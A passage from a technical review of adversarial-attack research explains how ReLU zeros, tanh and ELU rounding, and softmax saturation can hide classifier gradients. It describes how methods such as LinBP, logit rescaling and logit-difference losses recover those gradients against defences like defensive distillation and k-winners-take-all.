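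*Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls this kind of error "wrong blocking". It also describes "over transmission", in which ReLU's derivative passes back gradient that it should have stopped. A natural case is an active unit just above zero, because the attacker can lower its output only a little before the unit switches off.

### How often is the whole gradient zero?

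A single-unit ReLU network has a zero gradient whenever its unit is inactive, but a larger network has one only when every unit in some layer is inactive, leaving aside exact cancellation. Suppose a layer has 64 units, each independently active half the time. The probability that all are inactive is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so a tester would almost certainly never come across such an input.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that units in freshly initialised ReLU networks were active for half their inputs on average. But by layer 50 of a plain network without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's pre-activations, individual units were either always active or always inactive.

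Training lowers the share of inputs on which a ReLU unit is active. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In layers without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), units were generally active on less than half of inputs after training, and the share tended to fall towards the output. If each of 64 units is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, all are inactive for about one input in 850. At 5%, all are inactive for about one in 27. This would be more common if units tended to switch off together.

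So a trained detector can have input gradients that are entirely zero, even if the simple calculation makes this look implausible. For example, a two-class network might label traffic benign when every unit in its last hidden layer is off. All such flows would get the same score, and FGSM and BIM would have no gradient with which to alter them.

A network whose gradient was completely zero for every input would be useless. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines a dead neuron as one that is inactive over the entire input domain, and a dead layer as one made up of dead neurons. A single dead layer makes the network dead, meaning that its output is constant. The intrusion detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.96, so they were not dead, and any completely zero gradients occurred for only some inputs.

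### Replacing the zeros during an attack

If ReLU's zero derivatives hide a useful direction, an attacker who knows the weights can replace them. Backward-pass substitution runs the network unchanged, so its labels and scores stay the same, but uses another function's derivative to compute the gradient. If the attack then succeeds much more often, the zero derivatives were hindering it.

The simplest substitute for the zero derivative is 1. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) introduced this as linear backpropagation, or LinBP. For a network with one hidden layer, LinBP sums vⱼwⱼ over all units instead of only the active ones. In the two-unit example above, this gives −1 + 10 = 9, which has the correct sign. LinBP in effect assumes that the attack can switch on inactive units, and it can give the wrong direction when the attack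 can't. With ε = 0.05, the second unit stays off and the best move is to the left, but LinBP still points right.

In deeper networks, Guo and colleagues apply LinBP only from a chosen layer onwards. In residual networks, they also rescale the result, because removing the zeros would otherwise shift too much of the gradient away from the networks' skip connections.

On a VGG-19 image network trained on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03, LinBP raised FGSM's success rate from 66.7% to 92.5%. The iterative attack already succeeded on 99.96% of images with the ordinary gradient, so LinBP could add at most 0.04 points. Removing the same ReLUs from the forward pass as well, without retraining, lowered FGSM's success rate to 45.0%; the gradient then came from a different, less accurate network.

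In *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested how the benefit depends on the number of steps. They ran the basic iterative attack on four CIFAR-10 networks, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 0.05. The success rates were as follows.

| Network | 5 steps, ordinary gradient | 5 steps, LinBP | 10 steps, ordinary gradient | 10 steps, LinBP |
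|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 97.8% | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 90.2% | 86.3% | 98.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 58.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% | 96.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.9% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 100% |

With 500 steps, both methods reached 100%. ReLU's zero derivatives slowed the attack considerably in these networks, but it eventually succeeded every time. Every step that switches a unit on adds that unit's term to the next gradient.

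The five-step figures also understate how effective an attack using the ordinary gradient can be. Five steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 0.039, so the attack could not use its full budget of 0.05. Doubling the budget to 0.1 left every five-step result unchanged. An attack with too few steps can therefore make a ReLU network look about 30 points more robust than it is, without any unusual masking. Since elShehaby and Matrawy's step counts are unknown, this could explain some of ReLU's advantage in their BIM and PGD results.

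Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the faster progress. They consider a random network with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights, and an attack that tries to reproduce the network's output at a known target x*, the "optimal" adversarial example. On average, LinBP's gradient is proportional to x − x*, so a step against it heads straight for the target. The ordinary gradient has an additional term, which depends on the angle Θ between x and x*:

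(d₂/2π) · ( Θx* − (‖x*‖/‖x‖) sin Θ · x )

Here d₂ is the number of hidden units. The extra term comes from units that are active at one of the two points but not the other, and it is zero when the points lie in the same direction. Li and colleagues prove that, for any given number of steps, LinBP gets at least as close to x* on average as ordinary backpropagation if the steps are small enough. The setting is artificial because real attackers do not know x* and do not minimise a squared distance between outputs. The step-size condition is easier to satisfy over fewer steps, which fits the experiments, where the gain was largest early on.

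A milder substitute for ReLU's derivative has a much smaller effect. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with a single PGD step and a perturbation limit of 4 grey levels. They kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the derivative of a steep softplus, 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ᶻ), in the backward pass. This substitution lowered accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9% for a normally trained network and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one.

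The substitute restores a substantial gradient only through units whose inputs are very close to zero, so ReLU's zeros could still hide more than these small drops suggest. The substitute's derivative is 0.27 at z = −0.1 but 0.000045 at z = −1. In the two-unit example, the gradient would still be about −1 and point the wrong way. Xie and colleagues were mainly interested in ReLU's abrupt change at the kink, and their test measures how much that change weakens a one-step attack.

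Adding steps strengthened the attack far more than smoothing the derivative did. Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained ReLU baseline was 33.0% accurate under a 200-step attack, compared with about 48% under a one-step attack with the same budget. They concluded that extra attack steps can make up for ReLU's poor gradient on the attacker's side. The conclusion comes from their training experiments, which address the separate question of whether smooth activations make better networks.

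### How much truncation does an attack tolerate?

In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) directly varied the number of zeros in the gradient. They used transferred attacks, computing adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and trying them on other networks. In one experiment they set a random share of the gradient to zero partway through the backward pass. In another they replaced a random share of ReLU's zero derivatives with ones. The success rates against a DenseNet were as follows:

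| Share of gradient masked, or of zeros replaced | Success with masking | Success with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 60.7% |
| 90% | 39.8% | 60.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 60.4% |

Masking half of the gradient lowered the attack's success rate by less than two points, and masking 90% still left more than three quarters of the original success rate. The attack failed only when the entire gradient was masked. Attacks that use the gradient's signs should withstand partial masking, because if a feature's derivative is the sum of many random terms, the sum of a random half of them has the same sign as the full sum for about three features in four.

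ReLU's own zeros hurt the attack more than random ones did, since removing half of them improved it by over nine points. Removing the other half brought no further gain. ReLU's zeros fall on exactly the units that the current input has pushed below zero, which may include the ones an attacker would most like to switch on.

Wang and colleagues then replaced ReLU's derivative with SiLU's and restored some of the gradient lost in the max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each patch. With PGD, the SiLU derivative alone raised the success rate against the DenseNet from 36.9% to 62.8%, and both changes together raised it to 70.7%, compared with 59.3% for LinBP.

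An attack's success on a different network is an imperfect measure of masking in the source network, because it also depends on how similar the two networks are. A substitute derivative could improve transfer by steering the attack toward weaknesses that many networks share, without finding any new ones in the source. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LinBP raised the iterative attack's success on a wide ResNet, which was not the source network, from 64.3% to 91.6%, while success on the source was already at its ceiling. These transfer results support the claim that ReLU's zeros degrade the gradient, but they don't show that the zeros prevent a thorough attack on the source network from finding adversarial examples.

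### Random ReLU networks

If inactive units generally blocked attacks, a network with half its units off should be hard to attack. A series of theorems about networks with random weights shows the opposite. The basic reason is easiest to see in a linear function f(x) = w·x with d inputs and a random w. The vectors w and x are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so f(x) is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step of length ‖x‖/√d along the gradient is enough to change its sign, and relative to x, that step gets shorter as d grows. (These results measure length in the ordinary Euclidean way, as the square root of the summed squares, and not by the largest change to a feature.)

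Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for any fixed nonzero input x and almost all choices of Gaussian weights, following the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension.

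Their proof accounts for inactive units. At the starting point, a constant fraction of the units in each layer are well above zero, and only about log d of these can switch off over the short distance the attack travels. Enough units therefore stay active to keep the gradient's length above a fixed constant the whole way, even if all the others are inactive, so the output must eventually cross zero.

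Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough in a network with a single hidden layer. For ReLU, the layer must be somewhat wider than the input, but its width must not grow exponentially with the input's size. For smooth activations they needed only the upper limit. Their argument rests on how rarely units switch. For a change of length R, they bound the probability that a given unit switches by

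R · √(2 log d / d) + 1/d

With R = 1, this is about 13% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 4% for 10,000 inputs. When few units switch, the gradient barely changes along the way, so a single step works almost as well as it would on a linear function.

Bubeck and colleagues add that their proof for ReLU would also work for a step along the sum of every unit's weighted term, whether or not the unit is active. LinBP uses this direction, which is the same for every input except for its sign. So in a wide random network, an attacker succeeds whether or not the attack keeps ReLU's zero derivatives.

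*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. The reason is again that the network is close to linear over a large ball around the input. However, the constants get worse quickly with depth. The paper also proves that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function and so has no adversarial examples.

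Montanari and Wu removed the limits on width and proved the one-step result for a broad class of activation functions, including ReLU, tanh and ELU. In the limit of large inputs and wide layers, networks using any of the three fail in the same way, so the theory gives no reason to expect the large gap that elShehaby and Matrawy found.

The theorems apply to intrusion detectors only loosely. They assume random weights without biases, while a detector's weights come from training. They also concern large d. A step of ‖x‖/√d is 9% of the input's length with 123 features but 29% with 12, which is not a small change. The steps in Bubeck and colleagues' experiments on random networks could also be large. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and units, a gradient step flipped the output's sign in every case they tried, but they allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which for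 50 inputs can be longer than the input itself.

Daniely and Schacham trained ReLU networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units per hidden layer, to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Gradient descent found adversarial examples for most of 1,000 images, even though these networks lacked the shrinking layers that the theorem requires. Each image vector had a length of 28, and the adversarial examples were a few units away.

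### Noisy gradients in deep networks

ReLU networks can also mislead an attack through gradients that are nonzero but change too quickly from one input to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call these "shattered gradients", while elShehaby and Matrawy use "shatter" to describe zeros that interrupt the backward pass.

In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over paths from input to output that run through active units only. Suppose two unrelated inputs each activate half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Then half the units active for the first input are also active for the second. A path through L layers contributes to both gradients only if all its units are active for both inputs, so the gradients share a fraction 1/2ᴸ of their paths. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that, in a plain network with suitably scaled random weights, the correlation between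 the gradients is also exactly 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.03 with five layers. In residual networks with batch normalisation and rescaling, the correlation falls far more slowly with depth, roughly as 1/√L.

They illustrated the effect with random networks that take a single number as input and have 200 units per layer. Across 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, the gradient of a network with one hidden layer drifted like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, even between neighbouring inputs. A multi-step attack on such a network would get little guidance from one step to the next.

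This does not contradict the theorems on random networks, which concern a fixed depth, high-dimensional inputs and points close to x. An attack compares gradients at points within the perturbation budget, where most units stay on or off as they were. If 10% of the active units in each of five layers switched off between two such points, the same path-counting gives 59% of paths in common, compared with 3% for unrelated inputs. How noisy the gradient is for an attacker therefore depends on how many units a perturbation within the budget can switch.

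Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks before training and expect training to reduce the noise. The intrusion detectors were trained and had at most five hidden layers, so their gradients should be much closer to the gradual drift than to white noise. This noise also grows with depth, yet the deeper ReLU detectors were easier to attack.

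## When do tanh, ELU and the softmax hide the gradient?

The derivatives of tanh and ELU never reach zero in exact arithmetic, but software stores only a limited number of digits, so both can round to zero once a unit saturates far enough. The softmax at the end of a classifier can also make the whole gradient round to zero, whichever activation function the hidden units use. The softmax was the cause in most of the well-studied cases.

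### Rounding in tanh and ELU

In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9. For large z, tanh(z) is about 1 − 2e⁻²ᶻ. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and software rounds anything within half that gap of 1 to 1. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most common libraries, compute the derivative from the stored output as 1 − tanh²(z), so they get exactly zero. The true derivative at that point is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which a 32-bit number can represent, so the error comes from the method of calculation.

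ELU's derivative for negative z is eᶻ, which stays above zero in 32-bit arithmetic until z is about −104, or −87 on hardware that discards the very smallest numbers. Some software instead computes the derivative by adding 1 to the unit's output, eᶻ − 1. That output rounds to −1 once z falls below about −17, which makes the computed derivative zero. TensorFlow's built-in ELU does this. PyTorch's ELU uses the exponential, except in the in-place version, which overwrites the input to save memory. The same ELU network can therefore have a zero gradient in TensorFlow but not in PyTorch.

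The thresholds depend on the precision of the arithmetic:

| Quantity that becomes exactly zero | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh derivative, as 1 − tanh²(z) | z beyond ±4.5 | z beyond ±9.0 | z beyond ±19.1 |
| ELU derivative, as output + 1 | z below −8.3 | z below −17.3 | z below −37.4 |
| ELU derivative, as eᶻ | z below −17.3 | z below −104 | z below −745 |

With standardised inputs and moderate weights, most pre-activations should stay well inside the 32-bit limits. Network traffic may produce exceptions, because features such as byte counts have long tails. A large transfer can lie tens of standard deviations above the mean and push a tanh unit's pre-activation past 9.

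Tanh can hide a gradient that ReLU and ELU preserve. Suppose a single unit has the pre-activation 50(x − 0.2), and x is labelled positive if the unit's output exceeds 0.5. At x = 0.4 the pre-activation is 10 and the computed tanh derivative is zero, so FGSM leaves x unchanged, even though a perturbation of ε = 0.3 could move it to x = 0.1, where the label is negative. ReLU and ELU both have a derivative of 1 at x = 0.4, so FGSM succeeds with either of them.

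Saturation can also mislead an attack without any rounding, because a saturated unit contributes very little to the gradient even when the attacker could push it back into its steep range. Let the label depend on the sign of

s(x) = φ(20(x + 0.25)) − 0.1x − 0.5

and start from x = 0 with ε = 0.3. All three activations give a positive score there, and the attacker wants a negative one. With tanh, the unit's pre-activation is 5 and its term in the gradient is only 0.004, so the −0.1 from the linear part decides the direction. The attacker moves right and gets only as far as s = 0.47, whereas moving left would have given −1.23. With ReLU or ELU the gradient is 19.9, which correctly leads left to a negative score. This is the tanh counterpart of the inactive ReLU unit that hides a useful direction.

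Ordinary tanh networks can still give an attack enough gradient to follow. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked a seven-layer tanh network trained on CIFAR-10. The adversarial examples had an average Euclidean distance from the original images of 0.101 when the attack targeted the runner-up class, and 0.310 when it targeted the least likely one. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.101 changes each value by about 0.002.

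### How a confident softmax removes the gradient

A classifier's final layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities Pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ). For an input with correct class y, the cross-entropy loss is therefore

L = −log P_y = −z_y + log Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives P_y − 1 for the correct class and Pᵢ for every other class. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker uses is

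∇ₓL = (P_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ Pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ  (over all i ≠ y)

Every coefficient in this sum shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. With two classes, the coefficients depend only on the logit margin m, the correct class's logit minus the other class's. The other class's probability is about e⁻ᵐ when m is large. In 32-bit arithmetic, P_y rounds to 1 once m exceeds about 17, so the correct-class part of the gradient becomes exactly zero.

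The remaining part stays nonzero until m reaches roughly 87 to 104, again depending on the hardware. When m is between 17 and that limit, the attack still raises the wrong class's logit but ignores the correct class's logit. This may weaken the attack only slightly when there are two classes, because raising one logit often lowers the other.

A detector with a single output can lose its gradient much sooner. Suppose it computes the probability of "malicious" as σ(s). The derivative of the loss with respect to s is σ(s) − 1 for a malicious flow and σ(s) for a benign one. If the software subtracts 1 from the rounded probability, a malicious flow with s above 17 has zero gradient, while a benign flow keeps a nonzero gradient down to about s = −87. FGSM would then fail on confidently detected malicious flows, which are the ones an attacker wants to disguise.

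Scaling up the logits can reduce the gradient to zero without changing any label, as in the two-feature example. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, pointed out that PGD therefore gets stuck on a model with large enough logits. Their attack uses the gradients of differences between logits, which do not vanish in this way. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, they ran PGD on a defended CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective.

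Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the same defence's accuracy in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. The model's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images. Under 100 steps of PGD, it was 79.1% with the cross-entropy loss but only 40.1% with a loss based on the difference between logits.

Yu and colleagues propose rescaling the logits before every step so that the two highest differ by a chosen value t. With two classes, the size of the gradient is then proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. The value of t doesn't need to be exact, since t = 1 gives 97% of the maximum.

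They also attribute cross-entropy's smaller shortfalls on other CIFAR-10 defences, typically one to three points, to rounding. This is less convincing because, with more than two classes, rescaling the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, which can improve the attack's direction even if nothing has rounded to zero.

An attacker can also avoid the problem by choosing a target class t and minimizing −log P_t. When the model is confident in the correct class y, the derivative of this loss is close to −1 with respect to the logit z_t and close to 1 with respect to z_y. The loss gradient is then nearly equal to the gradient of z_y − z_t, so the softmax barely shrinks it, provided the software computes the loss from the logits and not from a probability that has already rounded to zero.

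### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of softmax saturation comes from a defence that unintentionally multiplied the logits. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training two networks of the same shape in sequence. The first learns from the ordinary labels, with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, such as 100. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network is used with T set back to 1.

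This defence, called defensive distillation, cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one network. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained the effect the same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Because the softmax divides the logits by T during training, the network learns logits about T times larger to produce confident probabilities. The logits stay large when the softmax stops dividing by T. The absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again when computing the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack.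 It then made the distilled network classify 96.4% of images as a chosen wrong digit, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels.

A month later, a longer paper by Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three attacks based on differences between logits. All three succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. On MNIST, the max-norm attack needed an average change of 0.18 on the distilled network and 0.16 on the ordinary one, so distillation made little real difference. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had sharply reduced the success of the original attack, but with one of the new attacks, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example found.

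Using the logits does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. Carlini and Wagner found that an older logit-based attack failed on distilled networks even though its gradients did not vanish. The attack chose pixels by summing the changes to the logits of all the wrong classes. An unimportant change to the logit of a class that the network would not predict could therefore stop the attack from altering a useful pixel, and distillation made these unimportant changes larger.

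Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still resisted FGSM after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. This is evidence that rounding is not the only reason distillation resists attacks.

Later results suggest that a one-step attack can become effective again. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked ordinary and distilled CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 3/255. In the success rates below, a targeted attack counts only if it produces the chosen class.

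| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.4% | 13.9% |
| FGSM with a target class | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| BIM | 93.5% | 15.0% |
| BIM with a target class | 57.4% | 57.2% |

As expected from the softmax derivatives, distillation blocked most of the attacks that moved away from the correct class but had almost no effect on those that moved towards a target. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) counts defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking and reports that Papernot and co-workers later revised it to deal with its numerical instabilities.

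### Networks trained to saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, deliberately saturated the hidden units. They reasoned that small changes to the input would not easily pass through a network of units that respond like switches, as real neurons often do. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every pre-activation towards a flat part of the activation function. The flat parts are at large positive or negative values for sigmoid units and at negative values for ReLU, so with ReLU the penalty encourages inactive units.

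On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM reduced the accuracy of the ordinary sigmoid and ReLU networks to 0% and 0.4%. The saturated versions kept accuracies of 94.4% and 94.6%, higher than those of networks trained on adversarial examples. Stronger attacks often failed too. In some cases, 30 million steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, could not turn a 3 into a 7, although the image kept changing. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it can amplify a gradient that consists mostly of rounding errors. This might explain why the image changed without becoming a 7.

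In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own versions of these networks and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, every element of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of images, so FGSM returned those images unchanged. The few nonzero elements were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than those in an ordinary network.

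They repaired the sigmoid network's gradient by computing it with a lower gain, replacing σ(z) with σ(gz) for some g below 1. At z = 40, for example, the sigmoid rounds to 1 and its computed derivative is zero. With g = 0.1, the output is still 0.98, but the derivative σ′(4) is 0.018. They used this gradient to make adversarial examples and then tested them on the original network.

The softmax had saturated in the saturated ReLU network, so Brendel and Bethge scaled down the activations of the readout layer, which feeds the softmax, when computing the gradient. The two repairs changed the accuracy under FGSM as follows.

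| Saturated network | No attack | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with a stable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The stable attack fooled the original networks, so their robustness was almost entirely an artefact. Brendel and Bethge could not rule out that Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks behaved differently, because they did not have the original code.

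The ReLU result is relevant to elShehaby and Matrawy's explanation because training had pushed this network's hidden units towards the region where ReLU's derivative is zero. Even so, rescaling the readout was enough for a single FGSM step to fool the network on about nine images in ten. Most of its apparent robustness therefore came from the softmax, and the units that remained active carried enough gradient for FGSM to work. The attack failed on the remaining 8.4% of images, compared with the 0.2% Brendel and Bethge measured for an ordinary ReLU network. Inactive units or a small amount of real robustness could account for some of that difference.

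### Saturating functions on the outputs

Tuna and colleagues noticed that an attack can get around defensive distillation by using a target class, and designed a defence to block that route as well. They applied a sigmoid or tanh to each logit before the softmax. They divided the input to this extra function by a temperature of 20 or 50 during training and removed the division afterwards. The logits become large, so the extra function saturates when the network is in use.

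With tanh, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit zₖ gains an additional factor:

(Pₖ − oₖ) · (1 − tanh²(zₖ))

Here oₖ is 1 for the class whose loss the attacker uses and 0 for the others. Choosing a target class makes the first factor large, but the second is still close to zero. The softmax is far from saturated, because its inputs lie between −1 and 1. With ten classes, no probability can exceed e/(e + 9e⁻¹), or about 0.45.

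On MNIST with a budget of 0.2, BIM succeeded on 98.2% of images for the ordinary network and 0.08% for the tanh version. Targeted BIM succeeded on 90.1% and 0.04%, respectively. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which broke distillation, fell from 100% to 0.11%.

Tuna and colleagues call this robustness, but they describe the mechanism as zeroing out the gradients, and they report no adaptive attack. An obvious adaptive attack would use the logits from before the added tanh. Tanh is an increasing function, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest output, apart from ties caused by rounding. An attack on the difference between those logits would therefore target the same decision without going through the tanh, whose derivative vanishes. A logit-based attack applied to the tanh outputs still includes that derivative, which probably explains why Carlini and Wagner's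 attack failed here.

The hidden units in all these networks were ReLUs. The added tanh and sigmoid functions hid the gradient much more effectively than the ReLUs did, although tanh and sigmoid would be easy to trace according to elShehaby and Matrawy's argument.

### Ballot readers with no defence

Distillation and the saturation penalty both altered training in an unusual way, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* shows that ordinary training can also hide the gradient. Its networks had to tell filled ballot bubbles from empty ones, a task so easy that most were at least 99.9% accurate. The cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit, so training can keep enlarging the logits long after the network gets every example right.

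Two similar-looking marks fell on either side of the threshold. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8. Its wrong-class probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned zero, which made the gradient zero too. The other had a margin of 36.6 and a wrong-class probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which was large enough for an attack that uses only the gradient's signs.

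The problem could also affect only one of the two classes. In a small convolutional ReLU network trained on clearly filled and empty bubbles, the gradient at the first attack step was entirely zero for all 500 filled bubbles and for none of the 500 empty ones. An average over both classes would not have shown this difference.

The researchers attacked the networks with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They used either the cross-entropy loss or the difference between the two logits. The second option simplifies a loss from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack paper, because the original loss requires at least three classes. An intrusion detector with two labels would need the same simplification. The following are some of the robust accuracies at very large budgets.

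| Network | Cross-entropy, 64/255 | Cross-entropy, 255/255 | Logit difference, 64/255 | Logit difference, 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, clear bubbles only | 100% | 50.0% | 58.4% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | 0% | 45.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | 64.5% | 64.4% | 0% | 0% |

True robust accuracy is zero at 255/255, so any nonzero figure at that budget means the attack failed on some inputs. VGG-16 appears to become more robust as the budget grows from 64/255 to 255/255, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget.

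Switching to another iterative attack with the same loss did not help. PGD and a variant with momentum both left the ResNet-20 in the table at 16.6% accuracy at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. Against the ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, all three iterative attacks failed completely at 255/255, but FGSM reduced accuracy to 0%. The paper does not explain why. A zero gradient at the original image should have stopped FGSM too, so the FGSM run may have started from a different point or computed the gradient differently.

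### Could the softmax explain ReLU's advantage?

Like the ballot readers, the intrusion detectors have two labels and very high accuracy, and the small ReLU network that elShehaby and Matrawy recommend also has no special defence. Softmax saturation is therefore a plausible cause of some failed attacks, and there is reason to expect it more often with ReLU than with tanh.

The logit margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs hⱼ:

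m = Σⱼ (v_yj − v_oj) hⱼ + b

Here v_yj and v_oj are the weights from unit j to the correct class and the other class, and b is the difference between the two biases. A tanh output never exceeds 1 in size, so the margin cannot exceed the sum of the absolute weight differences plus |b|. With 64 units, an average absolute weight difference of 0.2 and no bias, that limit is 12.8. With a margin that small, the correct-class part of the gradient would never round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, but larger weights would raise the limit.

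ReLU outputs have no upper limit. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input feature doubles every logit, so a flow with extreme feature values can have a very large margin. FGSM, BIM and PGD with the cross-entropy loss would fail on such a flow even if most hidden units were active.

However, ELU is also unbounded, so an extreme flow can produce an equally large margin. If unbounded outputs were why attacks failed on the ReLU detectors, attacks should also have failed on the ELU detectors, but those were much easier to attack.

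Softmax saturation could still contribute to the difference between ReLU and ELU if training happened to give the ReLU detectors larger margins. Comparing the logits would show whether it did, and repeating BIM with the difference between the two logits as its loss would show how much saturation mattered. If the ReLU detectors were still harder to attack, the cause would have to be either the hidden units or a real difference in robustness.

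## What happened to defences that worked by hiding the gradient?

Most defences known to have hidden the gradient lost much or all of their claimed robustness when attacked with a suitable method. The closest precedent for the ReLU claim is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation function designed to replace ReLU and make the gradient useless.

### How k-winners-take-all works

A ReLU unit's output depends only on its own pre-activation. In the k-WTA networks of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, it also depends on how the unit ranks within its layer. If y is the list of a layer's pre-activations, unit j outputs

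φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise.

The value of k is γN, rounded down, where N is the number of units in the layer and γ is a constant called the sparsity ratio. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 64 units keeps six values and sets the other 58 to zero.

Suppose a layer has four units with pre-activations (3, 2, 1.99, −1), and k = 2. The layer outputs (3, 2, 0, 0). If a unit in the next layer gives the second value a weight of 5, the third a weight of −5, and the others a weight of 0, its pre-activation is 10. If the third value then rises by 0.02, the third unit overtakes the second, the layer outputs (3, 0, 2.01, 0), and the next unit's pre-activation drops to −10.05. An attacker could not have predicted this drop from the gradient, because the derivative with respect to the third value was zero. With ReLU, the same change would have moved the next unit's pre-activation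 from 0.05 to −0.05, exactly as calculated from the gradient.

A k-WTA network's scores jump wherever the set of winning units changes, whereas a ReLU network's scores are continuous because a unit that switches on starts from zero. Xiao and colleagues argue that the k-WTA jumps are so dense that almost any small step from an input crosses one. They prove a version of this for a single layer with random weights. If the layer is wide enough, an input that differs in direction from the original by more than a given amount will almost certainly have a different set of winners. The wider the layer, the smaller that amount can be. Keeping a smaller fraction γ of the units active tends to make each jump larger.

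Training also needs a gradient, but with respect to the weights. Xiao and colleagues argue that the jumps are sparse when the weights change and the input stays fixed, because a network has far more weights than input features. They had no difficulty training the networks, although for γ below 0.2 they started with a larger γ and reduced it in small steps.

They openly aimed for a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that attackers had beaten earlier defences of this kind by approximating the hidden gradient. But they said they knew of no smooth function that could stand in for k-WTA during the backward pass, and that the errors of any substitute would build up from layer to layer.

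### How averaging the gradient defeated it

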